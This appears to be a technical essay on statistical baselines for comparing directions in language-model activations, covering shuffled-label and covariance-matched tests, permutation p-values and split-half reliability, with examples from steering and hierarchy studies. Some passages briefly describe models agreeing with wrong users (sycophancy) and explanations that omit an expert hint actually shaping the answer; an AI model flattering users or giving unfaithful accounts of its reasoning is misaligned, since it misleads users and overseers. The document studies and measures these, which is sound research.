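The claim holds exactly, even though the hierarchy is invented. The critique prints sums, which would give -2, but the argument works with averages. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can make the token vectors only approximately orthogonal. According to the critique, the deviations should be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, and the result is trivial.

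However, high dimensionality cannot be the whole explanation. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, $p \cdot c$ would be near zero and $p \cdot (c-p)$ would be about $-\lVert p \rVert^2$. For parent and child vectors of equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $c-p$ would be about -0.71. The right angle in the six-letter example depends on the parent and child sharing a word.

In response to an earlier version of the critique, Park and colleagues agreed that their first experiments lacked baselines, and they added several in a second version in October 2024. One replaced each parent with a random one. Another shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that a "mammal" category might contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running" while still being a subset of its parent. They also repeated the test with separate words for the parent and child vectors, which removes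 the overlap:

| Unembedding vectors | Do parent and child share words? | Is the parent orthogonal to the step from parent to child? |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | Yes |
| Real, with a random parent | No | No |
| Shuffled | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled | No | No |
| Real | No | Yes |

Park and colleagues correctly took the nonzero cosines in the random-parent baseline as a sign that the right angles do not come from high dimensionality alone. But the baseline does not show that meaning produces the right angles. Any unrelated parent gives a strongly negative cosine, because the parent's vector is one of the two being compared and is also subtracted to form the other.

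The last two rows are much better evidence. If the parent and child come from separate words, $p \cdot c$ can equal $\lVert p \rVert^2$ only if the child's words have, on average, as large a component along $p$ as the parent's words do. The real word lists for mammals and other animals pass this test, and shuffled lists fail it. This is evidence that words of the same kind share a component beyond what whitening and overlapping word lists produce.

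The critique shows that the original plots could not distinguish a real hierarchy from an invented one, or a trained model from an untrained one. Its stronger conclusion, that the orthogonality is trivial, does not fit the results with separate words. Its example of joy and sadness is also flawed, because the plot never included an estimated vector for joy. When Park and colleagues estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. By the critique's reasoning, opposites should have a negative cosine, but both vectors come from emotion words, so a modest positive one is not surprising.

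Later work has narrowed the original claim but not overturned it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the original method covers only the unembedding layer and concepts with single-token names, so it excludes concepts such as "Babe Ruth". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical structure is real and robust, but traces it to how often words appear near each other and argues that the structure does not require exactly orthogonal directions.

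The same arithmetic applies when a steering vector and a prompt-induced shift are both computed from the same unprompted runs with true answers, as in the invented honesty example. If the averages for true, false and prompted true answers were only independent noise of equal size, the two difference vectors would have an expected cosine of about -0.5. Isotropic and covariance-matched random baselines would not show this bias, because they draw the two vectors independently. Computing the two vectors from separate texts would remove it.

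### Real eigenvalues with random directions

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tests whether the particular directions in the causal inner product matter, rather than the words in a category, which shuffling token vectors tests. The experiment measures whether whitening helps to carry a concept vector from one language to another within a model. The method whitens the vector with the first language's unembedding covariance, rotates it to fit the second language, and reverses the whitening with the second language's covariance. A higher cosine between the resulting vector and the second language's own vector for that concept means a better transfer.

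The matched-spectrum test uses fake covariance matrices for comparison. Any covariance matrix can be written as $U \Lambda U^\top$, where $\Lambda$ holds the variances and $U$ the directions they belong to. The test keeps $\Lambda$ and replaces $U$ with a random rotation, so the fake matrix stretches the space by the same amounts as the real one, but along arbitrary axes. The test covered 17 models and four language pairs, with five random rotations for each of the 68 combinations.

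Whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the fake one beat it 51.0% of the time. The cosine rose by an average of 0.0009 with the real matrix and 0.0010 with the fake one, and a paired test of the difference gave p = 0.95. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions in general, but these results show hardly any benefit to explain. The test is good evidence against using the causal inner product to transfer concepts between languages, but it provides little evidence about other uses, including the hierarchy result.

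A secondary finding of the study, that concept vectors lay disproportionately in low-variance directions, matters more for choosing a baseline. Acharya and colleagues took mean-difference vectors for 27 simple concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, and measured how their squared length was spread over the axes of the unembedding covariance. Counting from the highest-variance axis, the axes that held half of a random direction's squared length covered 76% of the total variance, compared with 93% for the concept vectors. Three of the 17 models showed no such gap or a reversed one.

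Some of this follows from subtraction, which cancels whatever two paired words have in common. Directions that did not come from subtraction, such as the weights of linear classifiers, showed a similar pattern in the models tested. If mean-difference vectors avoid the directions in which activations vary most, random vectors with the covariance of raw activations will have larger cosines than unrelated difference vectors do, and a real link could look like chance. The covariance of the differences themselves is a better match. The study measured the variance of unembedding vectors, so it does not show how large the discrepancy would be for activations.

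### One overlap with two baselines

How much a baseline should preserve depends on the question, and the choice can decide the result. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the directions that most affect the output of models from different families. To make them comparable, he expressed each direction as the changes it causes in the probabilities of words. The leading six directions had an average overlap of 0.698, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. (This compares sets of directions across models, unlike a cosine between two difference vectors in one model.)

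Shuffling the words gave a baseline overlap of 0.025, far below the observed overlap. This baseline is correct, but it doesn't account for word probabilities, which matter because likely words can gain or lose much more probability than rare words in any model. A second baseline controlled for this by keeping the size of each word's change and randomising only the direction. It gave an overlap of 0.636, which the observed overlap exceeded by 0.063 (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.070). About 91% of the observed overlap therefore reflects which words are likely, and the remaining 9% reflects a further similarity between the models.

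### Structure that the raw cosine misses

High-variance directions can also hide a real similarity. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models hold long conversations while playing 30 different characters, and tried to identify the character from a single activation. One method looked at the ten activations with the highest cosine to it. The other was a linear classifier trained on the same data. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen activation from the right character above one from another character, with 0.5 being chance:

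| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions taken from the classifier | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, ten highest-variance dimensions | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Information about the character was plainly present, but the raw cosine missed much of it. Subtracting the overall mean or removing the top few directions did not fully correct this. A similar test on the sentiment of single sentences showed no consistent benefit from the classifier's dimensions, so the problem does not arise everywhere.

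The objection applies less directly to mean-difference vectors. Sun and colleagues compared individual activations, which contain everything about a conversation, while averaging and subtracting remove much of what is unrelated to the character. Still, a prompt's vector and a steering vector could agree on the few directions that matter for a behaviour but differ in irrelevant, high-variance directions, which would give a low raw cosine. A researcher could check for this by projecting both vectors onto directions learned from separate data. The baseline would need the same projection, because in ten dimensions even isotropic random vectors have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.32.

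## Shuffled labels in an audit of an anti-sycophancy steering vector

The covariance-matched baseline draws directions from a summary of the data, while the shuffled-label baseline keeps the activations and changes only the condition each one is assigned to. With paired data, a researcher swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half, then averages the differences again. The new vector comes from the same texts, layer and arithmetic as the real one, so it seems to be the strictest comparison available. *SteerCheck* (August 2026), by Luo, Liang and Xuan, measured how much of the original direction remains after shuffling.

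### Three families of random directions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues built a steering vector against it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences within 128 contrast pairs. In every pair, the sycophantic answer began with "Yes" and the other with "No".

The researchers then drew 320 random directions from each of three families. The first was isotropic. The second was restricted to the span of the top eight principal components, the axes along which the activations varied most. The third used sign randomisation, the shuffled-label baseline for paired data, which reverses each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging.

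Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled every direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by nearly the same amount. They measured this change with KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Then they steered with each direction and recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the non-sycophantic answer, as a difference in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The real vector moved it by 4.23 on average.

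| Family | SD of cosine with the real vector | 5th to 95th percentile of cosines | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effects | Effect at least as large as the real vector's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | -0.02 to 0.02 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight principal components | 0.338 | -0.55 to 0.57 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | -0.87 to 0.88 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

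The isotropic spread equals $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the model's 5,120 dimensions. If the steering vector lay entirely within the top eight components, its cosines with random directions there would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354. The measured 0.338 implies that those components hold about 91% of the vector's squared length.

The sign-randomised cosines spread about as widely as those between random directions in three dimensions. A quarter of the draws reached 0.5 and about one in twenty reached 0.9, so shuffling the labels barely changed the vector's direction in many draws. The four draws that had a larger effect than the real vector had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it.

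### Why more pairs do not narrow the spread

As with the covariance-matched baseline, more data shortens the random vectors without narrowing the spread of their cosines. Let $d_i$ be the difference within pair $i$, $\bar d$ the average of the $n$ differences, and $u = \bar d / \lVert \bar d \rVert$ the direction of the real vector. With random signs $\epsilon_i$ of +1 or -1, the shuffled vector is

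$$\tilde v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i$$

Its cosine with the real vector is its component along $u$ divided by its length. Start with the component, which is the average of the numbers $\epsilon_i (d_i \cdot u)$. The signs are independent and average to zero, so when we square the sum, all products of different pairs drop out in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\tilde v \cdot u)^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i \cdot u)^2}{n}$$

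Here rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average square. The same cancellation gives the expected squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lVert \tilde v \rVert^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)^2}{n}$$

Both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. If the length stays fairly close to its typical value, we can divide one by the other, and $n$ cancels:

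$$\text{SD}[\cos(\tilde v, \bar d)] \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

$A^2$ is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along their average direction. In the Qwen3-14B audit, $A$ was 0.606, so that share was 37%. The measured spread was 0.577, slightly lower than $A$, probably because a shuffled vector with a large component along $u$ tends to be longer, which limits its cosine.

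Four pairs are enough to see the whole distribution. Take a residual stream with four numbers and the pair differences (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, -1, -1), (1, -1, 1, -1) and (1, -1, -1, 1). Their average is (1, 0, 0, 0). Each difference has length 2 and a component of 1 along the average, so $A$ = 0.5. The four differences are at right angles to each other, which gives every shuffled vector a length of exactly 1 and a cosine equal to the sum of the signs divided by 4:

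| Signs | Number of patterns | Cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four plus | 1 | 1 |
| Three plus, one minus | 4 | 0.5 |
| Two plus, two minus | 6 | 0 |
| One plus, three minus | 4 | -0.5 |
| Four minus | 1 | -1 |

These 16 cosines have a standard deviation of exactly 0.5. Suppose the researcher then collects 100 pairs, and each of the four differences occurs 25 times. The real vector still has length 1, but the typical shuffled vector shrinks to length 0.2. The standard deviation of the cosine is still exactly 0.5, so it doesn't reveal the shrinkage. Rescaling every direction to the same disturbance, as the audit did, also hides it.

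This can make a good steering vector fail the test. If every pair had the same difference, each shuffled vector would point in either the same direction as the real one or the opposite direction. About half the shuffles would then reproduce the full effect, and the real vector could never outperform them, however many pairs the researcher collected. A test based on the length of the average difference would avoid this problem.

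$A$ can also be high when the pairs disagree, as long as they disagree mostly along the average direction, so it is not simply a signal-to-noise ratio. An earlier draft of *SteerCheck* used such a ratio. It happened to fit layer 28, but its correlation with the measured spreads across a wider set of cases was only 0.26.

That wider set had 21 cases, covering seven layers each for anti-sycophancy pairs in Qwen3-14B, anti-sycophancy pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, and pairs about compliance with harmless requests in Qwen3-14B. Luo and colleagues simulated 4,000 shuffles per case from stored activations. The standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across cases, and in the most extreme case 48% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5. Predictions from $A$ had a correlation of 0.979 with these standard deviations and an average error of 0.075. All 21 cases come from two related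 series of models, so other models or concepts might give a narrower baseline.

### A shuffled steering vector against a prompt

Luo and colleagues compared shuffled vectors only with the real steering vector. A study of prompts needs the cosine between a shuffled steering vector and an unshuffled prompt-induced shift $w$. Their derivation does not cover this case, but it extends easily, because all it requires of $u$ is that it stays fixed during the shuffling. Replacing $u$ with $t = w / \lVert w \rVert$ gives

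$$\text{SD}[\cos(\tilde v, w)] \approx A_w = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i \cdot t)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

The catch is that real agreement between the prompt and the steering vector widens this baseline. Let $c$ be the observed cosine between $\bar d$ and $w$. The numbers $d_i \cdot t$ have an average of $c\lVert \bar d \rVert$, and a root mean square is never smaller than the size of the average. Therefore

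$$\frac{|c|}{A_w} \le \frac{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the largest number of standard deviations by which any cosine can differ from zero. For the four invented pairs, this limit is 2, so even a prompt that matches the steering vector perfectly can't exceed it.

Suppose a prompt shifts this model by (3, 4, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the steering vector. Of the 16 sign patterns, four give a cosine of at least 0.6: the real labels at 0.6, two shuffles at 0.7 and one at 0.8. The p-value is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, so a cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable here, although it would be very large compared with isotropic directions in a real model.

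If the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector are computed from some of the same runs, swapping a label also changes which run they share, so the researcher would have to recompute both vectors.

### Exchangeability, with and without pairs

A shuffled-label test assumes that if the labels were unrelated to the data, swapping them would leave the probability of the data unchanged. This property is called exchangeability, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests as tests of it. The version for pairs dates to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s on the heights of paired maize plants, which *Multiple testing* (2026) uses as an example. Fisher's 15 pairs allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sign patterns. Under exchangeability, all of them are equally likely, so the result for the real labels falls in the top 1% only 1% of the time.

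The null hypothesis is that the two members of each pair do not differ systematically in any way, not just in sycophancy. In the audit's data, swapping the labels also swaps "No" and "Yes". A vector that captured only those two words could therefore beat the shuffled-label baseline, because each word always goes with the same label. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this, since the answer order never varied.

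In a further experiment, the researchers steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, with a user who was either right or wrong about each, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering made both models favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong, under both scoring methods. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which looks more like a habit of opposing the user than like honesty.

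When texts have no natural pairs, researchers pool them and reassign the labels at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses sign flips for paired measurements and this unpaired permutation elsewhere. The two methods produce different baselines because a sign-flipped vector contains only variation within pairs, while a permuted one also contains differences in topic, length and other features of the texts. Permuting paired data as if unpaired would therefore bring back the question-specific effects that pairing had removed.

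In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an unpaired test that used a cosine as its statistic. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions in 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and subtracted the average activation for small-scale roles from the average for large-scale ones. The resulting axis had a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component of the role activations, which explained 53% of their variance.

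For shuffled roles, the counterpart of $A_w$ is the square root of that share, or 0.73, so a cosine of 0.972 is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Yet only about 20 of 20,000 shuffles gave a cosine at least that far from zero (p = 0.0011). Percentiles are again safer to use than standard deviations, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 however wide the baseline is.

The same study shows why the vector must be recomputed for each shuffle. Qin and colleagues also tested whether roles fell in the right order along the axis. When they kept the axis fixed and shuffled only the role labels, no shuffle did as well as the real labels, but when they rebuilt the axis from each set of shuffled labels, 13% of shuffles did.

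The test's validity also depends on which shuffles are allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test is valid if the relabellings form a group, which requires that applying any two in turn gives another in the set. The full set of sign patterns meets this requirement, but the set of balanced patterns, with as many pluses as minuses, does not, because applying a balanced pattern twice restores the original labels, and the pattern that leaves them unchanged is all pluses. They warn that balanced permutations can produce too many false positives.

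Balancing the signs makes a shuffled vector less similar to the real one. In the four-pair example, the six balanced patterns are the only ones with a cosine of zero. Luo and colleagues used balanced signs in a later experiment, with eight plus and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs. Steering vectors for continuing English text in French passed the full audit in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite only. None of the three passes was robust to a sensitivity analysis that allowed for a small departure from exchangeability. Because of this and the doubt about balanced signs, the passes are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest.

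### How small a p-value can get

With $B$ random shuffles, of which $b$ do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why leaving it out is dangerous. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have $b$ = 0 by chance, and the formula $b/B$ would give them p-values of zero, which survive any correction for multiple tests.

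In the sycophancy audit, no isotropic or principal-component direction matched the real effect, so $p$ = 1/321, or 0.0031, for each of these families. Four sign-randomised directions matched it, so $p$ = 5/321, or 0.0156. The significance threshold was 0.01 after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three and leaves the largest unchanged unless a smaller one exceeds it after correction. The corrected values were 0.0093, 0.0093 and 0.0156, so the steering vector failed the test against sign randomisation.

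The vector failed narrowly. It would have passed with two matching draws instead of four, and it would have passed easily at the more common threshold of 0.05. Four matching draws in 320 are also too few to establish whether the true share is above or below 1%.

The full audit also required that steering not badly hurt individual items. The seventh-lowest of the 128 item effects was -1.5, which failed against all three families. The overall verdict was negative, but the researchers had not established how often a good vector would pass this requirement.

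An earlier screen used only 100 draws per family. The smallest corrected p-value it could produce was 3/101, or 0.030, so no result could have met the threshold of 0.01, which requires at least 300 draws. The same limit appears in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), where separations of 0.30 and 0.76 between two groups of responses both have a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

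The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be, however many draws are made. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest two-sided p-value for $n$ pairs as $2/2^n$, because reversing every sign gives a result of equal size. With four pairs, the p-value cannot go below 0.125, and a threshold of 0.01 requires at least eight pairs.

### A valid test that cannot separate similar directions

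Luo and colleagues let the failed result of the sign-randomised test stand, rejecting the objection that the test was unfair because many of its supposedly random directions were close copies of the real one. A test is valid if it produces false positives no more often than it should, and that depends on exchangeability, not on how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one. But a valid test may still be unable to distinguish the real vector from similar directions, and here a quarter of the comparison set had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector.

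This distinction is right, and it limits what the failure means. The result shows that a few directions close to the real one worked about as well, which is hardly surprising, but it does not show that the labels were irrelevant. A pass would not have shown that the vector is specific to sycophancy either, since that requires a comparison with vectors for other concepts. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines with any such p-value, which takes a few lines of linear algebra.

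*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger study, which tested steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models, at 109 combinations of behaviour, model and strength. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answers by 0.124 on average, while the sign-randomised vectors averaged close to zero in every model. But the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the sign-randomised vectors in only 72.5% of cases, compared with 96.3% when the comparison was with isotropic directions of equal length.

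The average cosine between the shuffled vectors and the real one can be near zero even when the individual cosines vary widely, because positive values cancel negative ones. Raj drew only 20 directions per case and treats these percentages as descriptive.

### How the effect rose with the cosine

Because Luo and colleagues had measured the effect of all 960 directions, they could also plot it against the cosine with the real vector. They grouped the directions by cosine:

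| Average cosine | Effect as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| -0.88 | -80% |
| -0.49 | -17% |
| -0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

The effect rises with the cosine throughout, but not proportionally. Directions with a cosine near 0.30 had 73% of the steering vector's effect. Directions at right angles to it had 29%, so part of the effect apparently comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Within the sign-randomised family, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

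The equal disturbance may explain some of the flattening. If the steering vector disturbs neutral text more per unit of length than most directions do, then a direction only partly aligned with it can be added at greater strength before reaching the same limit. The researchers did not test this. They also mixed random directions with the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and found that a low cosine can accompany a large effect. Mixtures with a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient had an average effect of 4.27, slightly above the real vector's 4.23. The real vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.15.

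The table doesn't provide a reliable way to convert cosines to behaviour, because it covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues made it after seeing the results. The groups also mix the three families. No isotropic direction had a cosine near 0.30, so the directions in that group are sign-randomised vectors or mixtures of the top eight components, which may share more with the steering vector than you would expect from their cosine.

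Across behaviours, the relation is much weaker. When Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured another, the cosine between the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the measured behaviour. The absolute cosine had almost no relation to the size of the change (0.04).

### Two baselines for two questions

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) used both shuffled labels and matched covariance. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence naming a wrong option as an expert's conclusion, then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanations used the expert's choice, which the explanations rarely mentioned.

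The audit fitted a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, then erased the part of the residual stream that lay along it. It measured the resulting change in the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, as a share of the change when the expert names a different option. Erasing a covariance-matched direction tests whether any direction with realistic geometry would have the same effect. Erasing a direction fitted to shuffled option labels tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the right labels.

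In Llama-3.2-3B, the two baselines led to different conclusions. Erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.28%, tiny but clearly above zero. Erasing the covariance-matched directions had average effects between -0.10% and -0.03%, even though it removed about 1.9 times as much from the activations as erasing the real one. The shuffled-label directions removed about as much as the real direction and reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect. With only the covariance-matched baseline, the effect would have looked specific to the expert's choice.

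Llama-3.2-1B was the only one of four models to pass Eftekharizadeh's criterion, and it did so in a variant that replaces the component along the direction instead of erasing it. But the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled-label directions and about twelve times as much as the covariance-matched ones, which could account for its larger effect.

Another possible explanation for the 61% to 76% is that shuffled directions reproduce the effect because they still point largely along the real direction. Eftekharizadeh permuted option labels rather than flipping signs, so the formula for $A$ does not apply exactly, but the shuffled directions still come from the same activation differences. The resemblance also matters more for erasure than for steering, because removing the component along $v$ is the same operation as removing the component along $-v$.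 A shuffled direction with a cosine of -0.9 therefore overlaps with the real one as much as a direction with a cosine of 0.9. The cosines between the shuffled and real directions would help distinguish the two explanations, and computing them requires no further runs of the model.

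## Split-half reliability of sentiment directions in three languages

Random directions and shuffled labels show how large a cosine can be when two vectors have no real connection. Sampling error can have the opposite effect, giving two vectors a low cosine even when their true directions are the same. Statisticians call this attenuation, and psychologists have corrected for it since 1904 by checking how well repeated measurements agree. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to mean-difference vectors for sentiment. In more than a third of their comparisons, the observed cosine was higher than the correction should allow.

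### How sampling error lowers a cosine

Write the estimates of two true differences, $u$ and $v$, as $\hat u = u + e_1$ and $\hat v = v + e_2$, and assume that the sampling errors are independent of each other. The inner product of the estimates has four parts:

$$\hat u \cdot \hat v = u \cdot v + u \cdot e_2 + e_1 \cdot v + e_1 \cdot e_2$$

The last three average to zero, so sampling error leaves the inner product unchanged on average. But it makes the vectors longer:

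$$\mathbb{E}[\lVert \hat u \rVert^2] = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}[\lVert e_1 \rVert^2] = \lVert u \rVert^2 (1 + q_1), \qquad q_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lVert e_1 \rVert^2]}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Here $q_1$ is the noise ratio of the first vector, and the second has its own noise ratio $q_2$. Dividing the inner product by the two typical lengths gives

$$\cos(\hat u, \hat v) \approx \frac{\cos(u, v)}{\sqrt{(1+q_1)(1+q_2)}}$$

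The approximation treats the lengths as fixed. That works well when the error spreads over many dimensions and less well when a few high-variance directions dominate it.

In the earlier sketch with 100 examples per class, the error was about as long as the true difference, so $q$ was about 1. If two such vectors have a true cosine of 0.8, their estimates will have a cosine of about 0.4. With 400 examples per class, the error shrinks while the true difference stays the same length, so $q$ falls to 0.25 and the expected cosine rises to 0.64.

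In *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?*, Ji (2026) states the same result for gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Ji compared an image generator's gradients on full-size and shrunken images. Training adds random noise to the images, and Ji estimated each gradient by averaging over a limited number of noise draws. For one pair of image sizes, the apparent gap between the gradients, measured in cosine, fell from 0.100 with four draws to 0.035 with eight and -0.016 with 16, so most of the gap was sampling error. Gradients from smaller images were also noisier, so attenuation alone could produce the pattern Ji would have expected from a real effect of image size.

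### From two halves of the data to a ceiling

Nobody can compute $q$ directly, because the true difference is unknown. Two independent estimates of the same direction get around this. Their true cosine is 1 and their noise ratios are equal, so their expected cosine is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

Collecting all the data twice is expensive, so researchers usually split what they have. A vector computed from half the data has twice the expected squared error, which gives the split-half reliability

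$$r = \frac{1}{1+2q}$$

Solving for the noise ratio gives $q = (1-r)/(2r)$, and putting that into the formula for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown correction. It converts the agreement between two half-sample vectors into the agreement expected between two full-sample vectors:

| Noise ratio $q$ | Cosine between halves, $r$ | Expected cosine between full-sample vectors, $R$ |
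|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

For two different vectors with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the formula for attenuation becomes

$$\cos(\hat u, \hat v) \approx \cos(u,v)\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the true directions are identical, the expected cosine is $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$, the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. This value is the reliability ceiling. Dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling gives the disattenuated cosine, which estimates the cosine between the true directions.

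In Zeng and colleagues' data, the lowest split-half cosines are 0.91 for text vectors and 0.45 for image vectors. Correction raises these to 0.95 and 0.62, so the ceiling on the text-image cosine is at least √(0.95 × 0.62), or 0.77. Dividing by 0.77 raises the text-image cosines for emotion only from 0.09 to 0.12 in Emu3.5 and from 0.02 to 0.03 in Liquid.

Reliability also reflects the number of pairs, which the shuffled-label baseline can fail to do. In the invented example with four pair differences at right angles, every way of splitting the four pairs gives two halves with a cosine of zero. Repeating each pair 25 times, for 100 pairs in total, raises the cosine between random halves to about 0.94 but does not narrow the baseline.

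The psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction for correlations in 1904. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of scores after subtracting each list's average, so the people in Spearman's formula correspond to the coordinates here. In a simulated example from *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, measurement error lowers a correlation of 0.71 among 200 people to 0.41.

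Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (1997), describes the dispute that Spearman's paper started. The statistician Karl Pearson had found correlations of about 0.5 between brothers for both physical and mental traits. Spearman corrected the value for mental ability for measurement error, which raised it to 0.8. Pearson called the correction formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1. Spearman answered that sampling error could cause this, and that researchers should then set the value to 1. In 1910, Spearman and William Brown published the formula for estimating a whole test's reliability from the correlation between its halves in adjacent articles, apparently having found it independently.

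### Pleased and annoyed messages

Said and colleagues studied English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they used 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics. One message in each pair expressed pleasure and the other annoyance. Native speakers wrote the Hausa and Yoruba messages without seeing the English ones. The researchers ran the messages through three sizes of Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and through AfroLlama, a model for African languages. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the final token and the average activation over all tokens (mean pooling).

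The researchers used ten topics only to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They split the fifteen into groups of seven and eight topics (28 and 32 pairs), computed a sentiment direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions. They averaged this cosine over 100 random splits.

Splitting by topic matters because pairs on the same topic are not independent. If two pairs about a late bus ended up in different halves, both halves would contain the same accidental features of messages about buses. This would raise the cosine between the two halves' directions without bringing either closer to the true sentiment direction. Traub quotes the psychologist Truman Kelley, who set a similar condition for comparable tests in 1923 when he warned against items so alike that memory would correlate the errors.

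The influence of individual writers is harder to rule out. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each on a separate block of topics, so most random divisions put some of each writer's topics in both halves. A writer's habit of ending annoyed messages with an exclamation mark, for example, could still increase agreement between the halves. The records of who wrote what were incomplete, so the researchers could not test whether the directions carry over to new writers.

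The researchers chose the layer on separate topics for a similar reason. Every layer is another chance to find a high cosine by luck, so reporting the best one from the same topics would exaggerate the agreement. But ten topics are few for choosing a layer. For Gemma 4 12B with mean pooling, they selected layer 3 for English, where agreement on the other fifteen topics was 0.473. When they repeated the whole procedure with other allocations of topics, this was the lowest of twenty values, and the median was 0.717.

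The final-token results for native texts were as follows, with the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) in brackets:

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98.3%) | 0.703 (76.7%) | 0.101 (62.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (80.8%) | 0.399 (68.3%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99.2%) | 0.598 (80.8%) | 0.185 (62.5%) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (96.7%) | 0.589 (86.7%) | 0.329 (74.2%) |

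Agreement was highest for English and lowest for Yoruba in every model. Across the twenty allocations of topics, this order held in all 77 cases where all three languages had a usable layer. With mean pooling, it held in 56 of 65 cases. The order therefore does not depend on one lucky allocation, but it has not been replicated on new data, because all the allocations reuse the same 100 pairs per language. Individual values were much less stable than the order. For example, the value for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B ranged from -0.117 to 0.275.

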